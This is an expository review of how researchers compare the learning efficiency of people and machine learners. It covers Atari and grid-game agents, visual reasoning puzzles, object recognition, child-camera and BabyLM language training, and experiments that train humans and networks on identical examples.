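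EMPA uses Bayes' rule to work out which set of rules best explains what has happened so far. It explores by bringing together objects that it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the results of its actions. For a game with ten kinds of object, it can represent more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules. It initially treats them all as equally likely, so its inductive bias lies mostly in which rules it can represent.

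The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured square. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 500 steps gets an efficiency score of 1 × 5/500 = 0.01, while one who wins two of the five in 500 steps gets 2/5 × 2/500 = 0.0016. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of 10 of people's on 79 of the 90 games. The improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

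The comparison with DQN mostly shows how much a head start helps. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, a stage at which DQN-style agents are still acting at random to explore. Tsividis and colleagues make this point themselves and do not offer DQN as a model of people.

EMPA's result is strong evidence that the right knowledge can let an agent learn as fast as people. But the games are written in the same description language as EMPA's hypotheses, so the correct rules were nearly always among those it could consider, which was not guaranteed for people. The researchers leave open whether the method would work as well in a world that did not fit its assumptions.

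Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, get their head start from pretraining instead. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people on 12 games of the same type. The models read a text description of each board and received general hints about such games, but had no training on the games themselves. The main measure was the number of steps before the first win on each level. The researchers calculated how far each system's distribution of steps was from people's, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a perfect match.

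| System | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 |
| EMPA | 0.49 |
| Improved DQN | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero V2, with its warm-up training counted | 3.22 |

The number of steps to a first win makes the models look more reliable than they were, because it leaves out levels that a player never won. People solved 75% of the levels they played, while the best reasoning model solved 65% and the weakest 11%. Pretraining may also have included similar games, and Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for what the models had learned from it.

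### Atari in two hours

Agents without this kind of head start have also become much faster. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps of practice on each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, close to the tester's two hours. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, list the results of successive agents, with the tester's score as 1:

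| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in the game and searches through predicted outcomes before it acts. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named it the best agent on the benchmark.

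In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (November 2026) combined five BBF networks by averaging their estimates. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, rose from 0.84 for a single network to 0.96 for the five, but the five used about eight times as much computation. Both figures come from a form of training that uses less computation than BBF's best. EfficientZero V2's interquartile mean, calculated from its published score on each game, is about 1.3, so the new agent does not seem to have overtaken it.

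The choice of average matters because a few games can dominate the mean. EfficientZero V2 scored almost 14 times as high as the tester on Breakout and about 12 times as high on Demon Attack, and these two games contribute over a third of its total. It beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. It scored zero on Freeway, as the random player did, and about 100 points on Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571.

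On Frostbite, the agent scored 1,136, or 25% of the tester's level after normalisation. According to Tsividis and colleagues, ordinary players score around 1,000 after about five minutes, so the agent's score after 1.85 hours roughly matched a person's after five minutes. On Breakout, by contrast, the agent scored far higher than the tester.

The benchmark probably makes agents look somewhat better than a random selection of Atari games would. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. It does not include Montezuma's Revenge, in which players must go a long way without earning any points.

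The human scores have stayed fixed while the agents improved. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits the scores to Mnih and colleagues, but *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) credits a 2016 paper by Wang and others. If researchers are unsure where the scores came from, they cannot be sure how much the players had practiced before setting each one.

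Agents no longer generally need more practice than people to match the tester's score on Atari games, at least if only practice on the game itself counts. People still have a clear advantage in the first few minutes and on games that reward planning, such as Frostbite.

### What to count as practice

The size of DQN's training advantage depends on which frames are counted. Mnih and colleagues report 50 million frames of training, counting only those on which DQN chose an action. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* counts every frame the game displayed and reports 200 million for the same training.

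| Unit | Tester | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of play | 2 | 924 |
| Frames displayed | 432,000 | 200 million |
| Choices, at one per four frames | 108,000 | 50 million |

Each row gives a ratio of about 460. Someone who compared DQN's 50 million with the tester's 432,000 would get 116.

Rounds are a worse unit because their length depends on skill. A beginner whose rounds last 30 seconds plays 120 in an hour, while a player whose rounds last five minutes plays 12. Counting rounds would make the beginner's hour look like ten times as much practice.

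Comparing hours of play can also mislead when the game pauses for one player but not the other. In the 90-game study, the games kept running while people thought, but paused until EMPA or DQN acted. Tsividis and colleagues therefore counted the player's own actions, so that people's thinking time didn't count against them.

None of these units includes what a learner does with its experience afterwards. DQN stored its experience and went over each frame about eight more times on average, and the best-performing version of BBF updates its weights eight times for every step of play. People may also replay a game in their heads, but nobody can count how often. Leaving out replays is reasonable when measuring how much contact with the game a learner needs, but less reasonable when measuring how much work the learning takes.

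A person can have more gaming experience than DQN if time spent on other games is counted. An hour a day for three years comes to about 1,100 hours, more than DQN had on any one game. Tsividis and colleagues recruited people who were new to the particular game, but they may have played others. Those earlier hours, like pretraining, matter if the question is whether people have a better learning method, but not if it is how soon a typical adult will master a new game.

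The developers' earlier attempts raise the same problem for the agent. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's hyperparameters by trying values on five of the 49 games, and the 924 hours do not include those trials. Botos and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for their DQN on each game. By the standard that Perez, Kiela and Cho apply to prompts, all this play should count towards the agent's total. Leaving it out is fair only if the settings also work on games that were not used to choose them, as DQN's did on many of the other 44.

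The comparison also depends on which human scores serve as the standard. Fan (2021) argues that the usual standard for "superhuman" play, a human tester's score, underestimates what people can do, and Moutarde and co-authors (2019) proposed using world records instead. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one agent, LBC, averaged 11,236% of the tester's level, but only 76.67% on a scale that sets the world record at 100% and limits the influence of extreme scores.

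World records also show that people can keep improving long after their first two hours of play. They are a suitable standard for testing the claim that an agent plays better than any person, but they are less useful for comparing learning speed because they do not include how many hours the player practiced.

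## Vision and language: accounting for a lifetime of experience

People who learn a new video game in minutes have already spent years looking at objects. That experience may also help with much simpler tasks, such as judging whether two shapes are the same. Networks often need thousands of examples to learn to do this. Researchers disagree about whether that is because networks lack something built into the brain or because they lack years of visual experience.

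### Twenty-three visual puzzles

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), 23 puzzles made of random closed outlines. In each puzzle, a hidden rule sorts images into two categories. The rule in puzzle 1 is whether the two shapes in an image are identical, and in puzzle 4 it is whether the small shape is inside the large one.

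Twenty people aged 18 to 21 saw one image at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right. Earlier images stayed on the screen in their correct categories. A person passed a puzzle by getting seven images in a row right, and failed after 35 images without such a run. People passed in 397 of 460 attempts, after seeing 6.3 images on average. That average excludes the failures, and counting each failure as 35 images raises it to about ten.

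The machine-learning programs of the time needed far more examples. With ten examples of each category, the better of two programs still did no better than chance. With 10,000 examples, its error was below 10% on only 11 of the 23 puzzles.

*Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) points out that the human and machine scores come from different procedures and are not directly comparable. People pass by getting seven images in a row right within 35 images, and they do so in 86% of attempts. A program that classifies 75% of images correctly would pass the same test about 77% of the time. The human test is therefore more lenient than it looks, although this leniency cannot explain a difference between ten images and thousands.

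A learner can also need few examples because it starts with the right features. In puzzle 16, the categories differ in whether paired shapes are mirror images or shifted copies, and 9 of the 20 people failed. The program reached an error rate of about 4% with only 100 examples because its developers had given it measurements that happen to reveal symmetry. People may likewise learn quickly partly because of features they acquired long before the experiment. Fleuret and colleagues were unsure whether young children, or people without training in logical reasoning, would do as well as their students.

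### The argument over feedback

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on a million images for each puzzle. The networks learned many of the spatial puzzles well but did worse on those about sameness. On puzzle 20, where the task is to tell whether one shape is a mirror image of the other, even the best network did little better than guessing, while people needed about six images to learn the task.

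The images in different puzzles also look different, so Kim and colleagues designed a second test that asked two questions about the same images: whether two small patterns were identical, and whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The networks quickly learned to answer the spatial question in every run. On the same-different question, more than half of the runs were still at chance after 20 million images when the patterns could appear anywhere in a large area. Making the patterns larger did not have this effect, although it greatly increased the number of possible patterns. Kim and colleagues infer that the networks were learning a separate template for each arrangement of the two patterns instead of a general rule.

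The problem became easy when the researchers separated the two patterns and gave each to its own copy of the network. In the brain, attention and perceptual grouping may separate the patterns, helped by feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The original networks were feed-forward, so information passed through them once, in one direction. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedback may be a key component of human visual reasoning.

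Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, showed that feedback is not necessary to solve the puzzles. They used ResNet-50, a much deeper feed-forward network, and pretrained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training on 28,000 images per puzzle, it reached high accuracy on all 23. They stress that this is far fewer than a million. But the standard ImageNet training set contains about 1.3 million photographs, so the totals are similar if we include pretraining.

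When Funke and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 images per puzzle, accuracy on the same-different puzzles again fell below accuracy on the spatial ones. They argue that this result still does not reveal a systematic difference between feed-forward networks and human vision. The low-data test is unfair because human vision has already been trained on many visual reasoning tasks. A human visual system learning both kinds of puzzle from scratch might also find the same-different ones harder. With so little data, a network's accuracy also depends heavily on training details unrelated to feedback.

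### Can experience explain the difference?

If Funke and colleagues are right, a network with relevant experience should need fewer examples. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 6,400 images of pairs of objects. On outlines like those in the SVRT, networks that started from random weights stayed at chance. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better, and those pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions, reached nearly 100% accuracy.

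Without further training of the CLIP transformer, a simple classifier could read the answer from its internal activity with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of object. Much of what the task requires was therefore present before the network was trained on any same-different examples. After training on outlines, the transformer also averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but after training on photographs, it was at chance on outlines. So even with pretraining, the choice of examples determined how far the network could generalise.

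Pretraining can also help without labels or captions. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports that networks first trained on unlabelled images learned new categories better in every low-data condition tested. The advantage shrank as the number of categories grew.

Other results show that experience is only one possible explanation. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the computational demands underlying visual reasoning*, trained networks on 500 to 120,000 images per puzzle. A ResNet-50 learned seven of the spatial puzzles well from 500 images but needed 120,000 for puzzle 21, in which one shape may be a shifted, resized and rotated copy of the other. Networks needed fewer examples for new puzzles after pretraining on SVRT images, but adding an attention mechanism instead reduced the number by a similar amount.

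The learning procedure can also make a large difference. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained small networks like Kim and colleagues' on ten same-different tasks, each with its own type of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance. When the researchers used MAML, the meta-learning method that searches for good starting weights, on exactly the same images, a network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect. It also scored about 95% on most types of shape it had not been trained on. These networks had no feedback and did not learn from photographs, so their earlier failure came at least partly from the way they learned.

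People also probably do not need a lifetime of experience to recognise sameness. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which newly hatched ducklings learned the concept from a single training example, and Tartaglini and colleagues cite one in which three-month-old babies learned to tell pairs of identical objects from pairs of different ones. The ducklings and babies had had little time to learn from what they saw. Evolution may have given them the ability, which would still be a head start, but a network could not match it by training on more photographs. These experiments used simpler tasks than the SVRT, so they do not show that people could solve puzzle 20 without any visual experience.

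The human data also give little sign that people find the idea of sameness difficult. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* notes that people's results, unlike networks', do not divide clearly into easy spatial puzzles and hard same-different ones. However, the four puzzles people found hardest all involve comparing shapes. Adults could also find both kinds easy simply because they have practised both.

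The same article describes a deep-learning system that solved many of the same-different puzzles with only 20 training images. Its developers had first converted each image into a form in which repeated shapes produce distinctive peaks. Like the program that did well on puzzle 16, the system needed few examples because people had already done the difficult part of the task.

Funke and colleagues' argument therefore shows that a network's low score after training on little data is not enough to conclude that it lacks a mechanism. The test still fairly compares learners together with their past experience, and in that comparison adults did far better than all the networks that learned from raw images.

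### More photographs and fewer mistakes

Giving a network more experience can also bring its object recognition closer to people's. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. The people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, they saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, and chose from 16 categories such as chair and dog.

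Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, and all of those networks were less accurate than people on average. The best networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. The amount of data had a larger effect than architecture or training method. Networks trained without labels did no better than those trained with labels, except for three whose advantage came from how their developers had varied the training images.

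People might have done better with more time to look. The result also depends on which objects researchers include. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, networks were at least as accurate as people on drills, plungers and safety pins, while people were clearly better on baskets, plates and vases.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined whether networks and people misclassify the same images. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 90.5% of images by chance. *Error consistency* corrects for this:

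error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 95% of images, their error consistency is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. Zero means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

On average, people's mistakes were more similar to each other's than any network's were to people's. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on five of the image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12. On those five, training on more images improved both accuracy and similarity to people's mistakes. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because two networks trained on similar amounts gave very different results. One trained on 300 million images was the most accurate of all but made unusual mistakes, while the version of CLIP trained on 400 million made the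 most human-like mistakes.

More experience can therefore remove a difference in accuracy while evidence remains that the model and humans use different methods. It may also make the test less demanding, because the training data may include images similar to those in the test. Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of the exact distortions, but likely that its training images included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

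### What children add

Adults have also often seen things in poor conditions, such as fog or darkness. If people become robust to distortion by accumulating such experience, young children should be much worse than adults at recognizing distorted images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, with 146 children aged 4 to 15. Children aged 4 to 6 already did well on distorted images, and better than networks trained on ImageNet. Like adults, the children relied mainly on an object's shape, whereas networks tend to rely more on texture.

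Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images children had seen, and concluded that children become robust with relatively little data. That conclusion depends on how the images are counted. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day and looks at three places per second, the child has had about 240 million glances by the age of five. A network that goes through ImageNet 90 times, a common training schedule, is shown about 115 million images, counting repeats. By this count, the child has had about twice as much experience as the network. But the child has spent much of that time looking at the same few rooms and people, while ImageNet contains over a million different photographs.

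Evidence from children is more informative than any estimate of total lifetime experience. A four-year-old has had a fraction of an adult's experience, so if experience with distorted images were the main cause of robustness, robustness should improve a great deal through childhood. The difference between young children and adults is small, which makes this explanation unlikely. However, the comparison cannot separate innate structure from what children learn in their first four years.

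### Networks that learn from a child's camera

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to train a network on what a child saw and heard. In the SAYCam project, babies wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings. The recordings span the ages of 6 to 25 months, cover about 1% of the child's waking hours, and contain 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

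The network learned to match each utterance to what the camera was recording at the time. In the test, it was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, the network's score fell almost to chance.

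The results were close partly because the test used frames from the same child's recordings, which resembled the network's training data more than CLIP's. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a white background, the network averaged only about 35%. Still, the experiment shows that a network without any built-in knowledge of language can learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's input. It doesn't show that the child learned them this way, and the researchers did not give the child the same test.

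Orhan and Lake (2024) studied vision alone in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child, then tested how useful the resulting features were for tasks such as recognising objects. On average, the best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. Recordings from two other children gave very similar results.

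More video might reduce the remaining 30%, since 200 hours is less than 1% of what a five-year-old has seen. Orhan (2023) extrapolated from smaller networks in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience*. By this estimate, a network with 2.5 billion weights could reach human accuracy on ImageNet after 20,000 hours of high-resolution video, about as much as a child sees in four and a half years. Current methods might therefore be sufficient, but nobody has trained a network on that much of a child's video.

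### Language from a hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on an amount of text that a child could plausibly encounter. Models in the main category may train on at most 100 million words, and those in a smaller category on at most 10 million. The organisers provide a collection that includes transcribed conversations, film subtitles and children's books.

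One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winner of the first round scored about 85%, slightly more than Llama 2, which was trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the original BLiMP study, people agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time, although BabyLM used a reduced version of the test. Llama 2 was better on tests of general language understanding.

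A hundred million words are therefore enough for a network to learn most of the grammar that BLiMP covers. But the limit applied only to the size of the text, and developers could train their models on it as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that submissions that used more computation tended to score higher. The second round also included a category for models trained on both images and text, but no submission in it beat the organisers' baseline models.

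In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text and added a category in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback. Such feedback makes the training more like a conversation, but it brings back some of the inequality that the challenge was meant to remove, since the larger model may have been trained on far more words than any child has heard. The 2026 round added a multilingual category.

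### How much people hear and see

Estimates of children's language input start from recordings. *Mapping the Early Language Environment* (Gilkerson et al., 2017) used all-day recordings from American families and found that adults spoke about 12,300 words a day near a child, or about 4.5 million a year.

| Learner | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|
| Child, by age 5 | 22 million |
| Child, by age 13 | 58 million |
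| BabyLM model, main category | 100 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion |

The figures for GPT-3 and Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, assume that a token is three-quarters of a word. Qwen3 received nearly half a million times as many words as the 13-year-old, and reasonable changes to the assumptions would not come close to removing this difference. The child's total leaves out books, television and other children, but includes a lot of speech between adults that a baby may ignore. Families also differ widely. Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that young children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, are spoken to for less than one minute per hour of daylight.

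For vision, the difference between human and model experience depends on what we count. At three glances per second, a 25-year-old has taken about 1.2 billion glances, more than the 940 million images in the largest training set that Geirhos and colleagues studied. If we count only clearly different scenes, people have seen far fewer. Researchers who compare sample efficiency in vision therefore have to state how they count, while a claim about language can hold under almost any method.

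### What the totals leave out

Two learners can receive the same number of words or images and still learn different amounts. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin over 12 sessions. Babies who played with a Mandarin speaker learned to distinguish two similar Mandarin sounds, but those who received the same material from a television or an audio recording did not. The groups would be equal by word count, although only the first had a person who responded to what the babies did.

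Choosing what to look at also matters. Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair could walk around, and its movements carried the other along in a gondola, so both saw much the same. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour, such as reaching out a paw when it approached a surface. A network that learns from video recorded by a child's head camera is like the kitten in the gondola, since it receives the results of the child's choices without making any.

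Children also learn through touch, smell and the movement of their own bodies. A child can use these senses to learn that a cup seen from above and from the side is one object, whereas a network has to infer this from images. However, no single sense seems essential for learning language, since children born blind learn to talk and deaf children learn sign language.

Counting repeated experiences can overstate how much useful information a learner received, but repetition may also help learning. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) proposes that repeated views of the same individual objects help babies generalise from few examples. If so, a child who sees one cup a thousand times has an advantage over a network that sees a thousand cups once each, and removing duplicates from the count would hide that advantage.

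Most of these omissions favour the child, so a network given the same number of words or frames still has less to learn from than the child did. If the network learns something anyway, as Vong and colleagues' network learned words, the omitted experience was not necessary for learning it. If it fails, the cause could be how it learns or anything the recording left out.

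## Training people and networks on the same examples

Researchers can train a person and a network on the same examples and then test both on the same new cases, even though they cannot give the network everything the person has experienced. This avoids the kind of inequality seen in the grid game, where only the agents had practised. The learners still differ in what they knew beforehand, which can matter more than the shared training.

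### Seven kinds of monkey

In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people and three networks to tell apart seven "monkey" categories, which included apes and a lemur. People saw 15 labelled photographs from each category, 105 in all, for 1.5 seconds each. They then classified 21 more photographs with feedback and 84 distorted ones without it. The distortions were a colour tint and a whirl effect at three strengths. The networks trained on the same 105 photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 14%.

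| Photographs | People (median) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 85.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Weak whirl | 81.0 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Medium whirl | 76.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| Strong whirl | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Colour tint | 81.0 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 |

Each row covers only 21 photographs, so people were ahead by just one or two photographs on the undistorted ones. The gap on tinted photographs is at least six, which is harder to attribute to the choice of pictures.

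People and networks got the same lesson, but the networks had already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, including these seven. They had seen roughly 1,200 labelled photographs of each animal, 80 times as many as in the lesson. People presumably also knew what animals such as gorillas looked like. The photographs in the experiment came from ImageNet too, so the networks may have seen some of them before. ResNet-50 got 81% of the weakly whirled photographs right without the lesson, the same as people, but only 71% with it.

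Van Dyck and Gruber accept that experience might help people with tinted pictures, but argue that it cannot explain people's advantage on whirls, which were new to both people and networks. They suggest that the networks did worse because they lack the brain's feedback connections. The experiment did not vary feedback, so it cannot separate this explanation from others.

They also report that people and networks mostly made unrelated errors. But on all four kinds of distorted photograph, AlexNet's errors correlated more strongly with people's errors than with those of either other network, so the low correlations do not show a clear divide between people and machines.

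Researchers can avoid familiar categories by inventing new ones. *Contrasting learning dynamics* describes an experiment in which people and networks learned three classes of unfamiliar 3D objects. People went through six rounds of training and testing, with feedback only during training. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* reports that networks matched people's data efficiency but showed a "generalisation lag". The networks first learned things specific to the training images and only later could apply what they had learned to new images, whereas people could do so immediately. A single test at the end of training could have missed this difference.

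### Learning curves for four rules

In *Human vs. supervised machine learning*, Kühl, Goutier and colleagues (2020) plotted learning curves for 44 people and three algorithms: logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network. The learners had to work out which 3 by 3 grids of black and white tiles followed a hidden rule. In each round they received five more labelled grids and then labelled five new ones. Each rule had ten rounds for people and 20 for the algorithms.

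| Rule | People | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five black tiles | At least 90% correct from 15 examples | About 50%, no better than guessing, even after 100 examples |
| Mirror symmetry | Just under 90% from 20 examples | Worse than people; the tree and the network improved slowly |
| At least one black row | Better than all three algorithms up to 50 examples | From 55 examples, not significantly worse than people after 50 |
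| At least one black diagonal | Lowest peak of the four rules | The tree beat people; the other two did about as well as people |

The decision tree could do well on diagonals without learning the rule. As Kühl and colleagues point out, both diagonals pass through the central tile, so that tile is black on every grid that follows the rule. It is also black on 144 of the 400 grids that don't. A learner that checked only the central tile would be right about all the grids that follow the rule and 64% of the others. Half the grids in the experiment followed the rule, so this learner would score 82% overall. For the rule about five black tiles, checking any single tile would give a score of only 54%.

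The researchers wanted a task that required no prior knowledge, but people had learned to count long before the experiment. Participants also carried experience from one rule to the next. By the fourth rule, a person had seen 150 labelled grids, while each algorithm started from scratch on each rule. The order of the games significantly affected people's scores, which may reflect this extra practice.

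People stopped improving after about 20 examples. Kühl and colleagues suggest that the participants had reached the limit of their working memory or were getting tired. But the labelled grids stayed on the screen and people could take notes, so they did not have to remember every example. Average accuracy could also level off because some people never found the rule. If 80% of people found it and the rest guessed, the average would stay at 90% until someone else worked it out.

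### Comparing responses to a change in training

Equal scores are weak evidence of a shared bias, since learners with different priors can make the same predictions. A better test is to change the training and see whether both learners respond the same way.

Suppose people average 85% after one training schedule and 75% after another. Network A scores 60% and 50%, while network B scores 85% and 95%. B matches people exactly on the first schedule, but only A scores 10 points lower on the second, as people do. If the researchers assigned people to schedules at random, both groups had the same prior experience on average, so the 10-point difference comes from the schedule. Prior experience that adds the same amount to both human scores doesn't change that difference.

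Experience can change how people respond to a training schedule, so people and networks may respond alike without sharing a bias. Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can hide a response. The evidence for a shared bias is stronger when people and networks respond alike to several changes in the schedule, especially if other plausible learners do not.

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that people and networks responded in opposite ways to the order of training. About 200 people learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group finished the first garden before starting the second (*blocked* training), and another had the two gardens in random order (*interleaved* training).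 A third group switched gardens every 20 trials, and a fourth switched every two.

All four groups then took a test with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order. The blocked group did better than the interleaved group by about half a standard deviation. It also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had experienced only one such change in training. The interleaved group was more likely to apply a single compromise rule to both gardens.

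A standard network, by contrast, had largely lost the first task after blocked training, because learning the second overwrote the weights that the first depended on, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The network forgot less when the researchers first let it learn the general appearance of the trees without labels. Similarly, blocked training helped people most if they tended to group trees by leaves and branches before the experiment. Part of the difference between people and the network may therefore come from what they knew about trees, or things like trees, when training began.

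People also benefit from blocked training with other material. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. The opening location, such as the "Jungle Brew House", determined which of two patterns the story followed, but nobody told them this. Models that did not separate the two patterns should have performed almost perfectly after interleaved training and shown interference after blocked training.

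But people sometimes experience interference too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues gave people and networks one task, then a second, then the first again. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second more easily but did worse when they returned to the first. This is compatible with the tree experiment, because the amount of interference may depend on how similar the tasks are, and leafiness and branchiness were independent of each other.

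### Repeated and varied examples

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) varied how often examples were repeated. On each trial, people saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, and had to choose the number that went with the central picture. During training, the correct number was always three steps clockwise from a copy of that picture in the ring. People could learn this rule or memorise the number for each picture.

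Four groups of 30 people had 150 training trials each. In one group, every central picture appeared only once. In the group with the most repetition, one picture appeared in the centre 139 times. Transformers trained on similarly even or uneven mixtures. Two tests, on which guessing would score 10%, then showed which strategy each learner had adopted. One used new pictures, so only the rule would work. The other used familiar pictures without a copy in the ring, so only memory would work.

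| Test | Learner | Varied training | Most repetitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | People | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Rule | Transformers | About 100% | About 10% |
| Memory | People | 7.3% | 97.4% |
| Memory | Transformers | About 10% | About 100% |

Part of this match follows from the task. People gain nothing from memorising pictures if no picture comes up twice, and they have little need for a rule if the same picture comes up almost every time. But two other types of network learned the training task without reliably learning the rule, so the match was not inevitable. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also report that people and transformers switched strategy at about the same level of repetition. They tested people at only four levels, so the point at which people switched is known only roughly.

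Mixing varied and repeated examples helped people and transformers learn both strategies, and 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers did so. The order of the examples affected them differently. People who saw varied examples first did better on the rule test than people who saw repeated ones first, and equally well on the memory test. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. Evidence that people and transformers share a bias in how they respond to the mixture of examples therefore does not show that they share one in how they respond to the order.

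A shared response can also come from earlier training. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from a finding about how people learn categories of lines. If one feature, such as length, determines the category, people learn better when they see all the examples of one category before the other. If the category depends on both length and angle, they learn better when the examples are mixed. A transformer starting from random weights always did better with mixed examples. After meta-learning, it did better with the same order as people in each case.

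The meta-learning tasks, however, all had simple rules and presented their examples in blocks. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank attribute the network's preference for blocks to those tasks. The match shows that one network can respond in both ways, but it is not independent evidence that people and transformers share a preference for blocks. The researchers also found an advantage for blocks in existing large language models, which they had not trained for this purpose. That evidence is more independent, although ordinary text also tends to keep related material together.

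### Pairs of tasks that people and machines rank differently

Researchers can avoid converting human practice into machine practice by comparing how hard two tasks are for each learner. In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) propose looking for pairs of tasks that people and machines rank in opposite order of difficulty. If people need 10 rounds to learn task A and 20 to learn task B, while a machine needs two million for A and one million for B, then A is the easier task for people and B is the easier task for the machine, even though the machine needs far more rounds for both.

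One suggested task is a game in which a player removes coloured blocks from a line and puts each one in a bucket at either end. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed. For example, the player might have to work from left to right and use the nearest bucket, or alternate between the buckets. The player learns the rule by seeing which moves succeed.

How hard a rule seems depends on the examples and their order, so researchers have to average over many training sequences. They can reset a machine before each sequence, but a person cannot deliberately forget a rule after discovering it. Each sequence therefore needs new participants, and Bier and colleagues estimate that a study might require hundreds of people or more. Even participants who are new to the game bring other experience to it.

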